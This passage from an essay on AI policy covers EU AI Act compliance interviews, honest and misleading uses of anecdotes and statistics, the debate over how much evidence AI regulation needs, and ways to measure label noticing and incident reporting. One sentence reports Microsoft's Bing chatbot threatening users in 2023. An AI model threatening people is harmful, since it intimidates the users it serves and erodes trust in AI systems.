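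Interviews are quicker. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, held in autumn 2025. Companies complained of duplicate paperwork and of not knowing whether their product counted as high-risk. Some interviewees described companies avoiding high-risk products altogether or deliberately not complying. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the interviews show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are. The answers would be a good starting point for a survey to measure that.

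### Advice for advocates

An advocate with a good story should say how many cases it comes from and how she found it. If she has a list of cases, she can pick one at random, or one near the middle, and say so. This makes the argument more honest, but it may not make the audience's beliefs much more accurate. In the headache experiment, people who knew a treatment's success rate still thought less of it after reading about one patient it didn't help.

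Graeber and colleagues found that people recalled a number better when it came with contextual details, and they advise pairing statistics with anecdotes that match them. "A third of banners have no direct way to refuse" is easy to forget. Readers may find it easier to remember that someone who sees a dozen banners in an evening will find no "Reject" button on about four of them.

The details of a study also affect how people use it. Vivalt and Coville ran an experiment with officials, aid workers and researchers, including 162 people at workshops on evaluating development programs. The participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. They did better when they saw the number of people in the study instead of the equivalent margin of error. But in the survey of American local officials, a larger sample hardly changed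 what they recommended, so reporting the sample size may not help much. Spohn and colleagues also compared what officials value with what nearly 16,000 research documents contain. They found that researchers rarely report costs, political conditions or whether anyone has replicated the result, so an advocate who can supply the cost is adding information that is usually missing.

Conceding what is true in an opponent's story also seems to help, if the advocate then answers the story. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled experiments and found that messages that raised an opposing argument and answered it were more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that raised an opposing argument without answering it were less persuasive than one-sided ones. A supporter of AI labels might say that cookie banners are a nuisance and often badly designed, then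 point out that nobody has to click on a label.

Someone who wants to mislead could also use all of this advice. Graeber and colleagues mention news outlets that reported individual cases of fraud in the 2020 American election, although such cases were rare exceptions. The outlets could have added a correct statistic and still left a false impression, because readers would remember the story longer than the statistic. Choosing the most extreme case to illustrate an average has a similar effect. So does reporting a change in percent because it sounds larger than it would in percentage points.

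Advocates can also use timing to mislead. Graeber and colleagues recommend presenting statistics close to the decision, before people forget them. An honest advocate can publish a figure weeks before a vote and repeat it on the morning of the vote. If she first releases it that morning, opponents have no chance to check it. A reasonable test is whether the argument would still persuade the audience if they knew how she had chosen the story, the unit and the timing.

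### How much evidence to wait for

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science." Members of Congress who opposed the bill had argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to rely on existing law until researchers understood AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In Europe, Mario Draghi asked for a pause in the AI Act's next stage until its drawbacks were better understood. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed that calls for "evidence-based" policy implied that bills such as SB 1047 were not based on evidence.

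In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. They compare recent calls for more evidence on AI with the testimony of a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence."

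Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document risks. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and labels on AI-generated content. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of the 15 as of February 2025, and the EU had adopted nine.

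Rishi Bommasani and colleagues are usually placed on the other side. In 2024 they wrote that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticized that article as too vague to act on, and pointed out that five of its seventeen authors had company ties it did not disclose. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group published a fuller case in *Science* and listed such ties. They acknowledge that industries have used demands for evidence to justify doing nothing. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, collect reports of harm and protect independent researchers.

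The two groups therefore agree on most of what to do first, but they differ more over how to handle dangers that nobody can yet measure. Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on marginal risk, another name for a counterfactual. They also suggest "if-then" rules, in which lawmakers decide in advance how to respond to particular findings. People can agree on such rules even if they disagree about whether a danger is real.

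Casper and colleagues may underestimate the cost of process rules. They write that if a duty to register large models applied to a few companies by mistake, the extra paperwork would be a "practically negligible" problem. That is plausible for a handful of large developers. But cookie consent and Proposition 65 warnings are process rules too, and they became expensive because they reached millions of websites and products. Of the 15 measures, labeling AI-generated content is the most likely to become expensive for the same reason.

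Casper and colleagues also respond to the fear that modest duties will grow. They argue that any growth will happen because the information persuaded lawmakers. But court rulings can also expand duties. CEQA, California's environmental review law, grew partly because a court read it broadly.

Requiring studies before changing the law tends to favor existing law, since nobody has to prove that the current rules work. Researchers cannot measure the effects of a law that doesn't exist, and companies hold much of the data on the risks. Acting on a story can be quicker and is sometimes right. California's attorney general supported the 2026 reform of Proposition 65 settlements by listing bad deals that judges had approved. These examples were enough to show that the law gave judges too little reason to refuse such deals, regardless of how common they were.

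The case for waiting is strongest when a rule would affect many people and be hard to undo. The EU rewrote its cookie rule in 2009 and is still trying to fix it 17 years later. A reporting duty for a few large companies carries less of that risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defend SB 53 on these grounds, as a law meant to generate evidence for later ones.

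Support for that kind of law has widened. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point." OpenAI, which had warned that SB 53 could hold back innovation, asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thinks Congress, rather than the states, should regulate AI.

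### What to measure now

The EU's labels have been compulsory since August 2026, so researchers can start measuring whether people notice them. They could adapt the American cookie experiment and ask volunteers to install a browser extension that hides some AI labels at random. A few minutes after a post appeared, the extension would prompt them to say whether it had a label and whether the picture was real. Repeating this every few months would show whether people notice the labels less over time.

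If 40 percent of people noticed a label at first and 30 percent did a year later, the study would need separate groups of only about 360 people each to detect the drop four times out of five, by the usual statistical standard. The main difficulty is that people do much of their scrolling in phone apps, where a browser extension doesn't work. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, which might show how long people pause on labeled posts.

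California could ask developers how many hours they spend on each duty under SB 53. Federal agencies already publish such estimates for their own forms, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to estimate how long each form takes and invite public comment. Companies should separately report the hours they would have spent anyway. Anthropic said the law mostly formalized what leading developers already did, and if so, the added hours should be few.

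Incident reports will be harder to interpret. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, without naming companies. A low number could mean that the models are safe, that the reporting threshold is too high or that companies are not reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." The summary would be more useful if it also showed how many tests companies ran and how many incidents they judged too minor to report.

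Developers will never hear about some incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting because anyone can download some AI models and run them at home. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

With a second, independent list, researchers could apply a method biologists use to count fish and estimate how many incidents both lists miss. In an invented example, developers report 20 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders' list contains half of the developers' incidents (10 of 20). If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30. The two lists together name 25, so about five are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if both lists tend to include the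 same dramatic cases, such as a hack like the one on Hugging Face, and they probably would.
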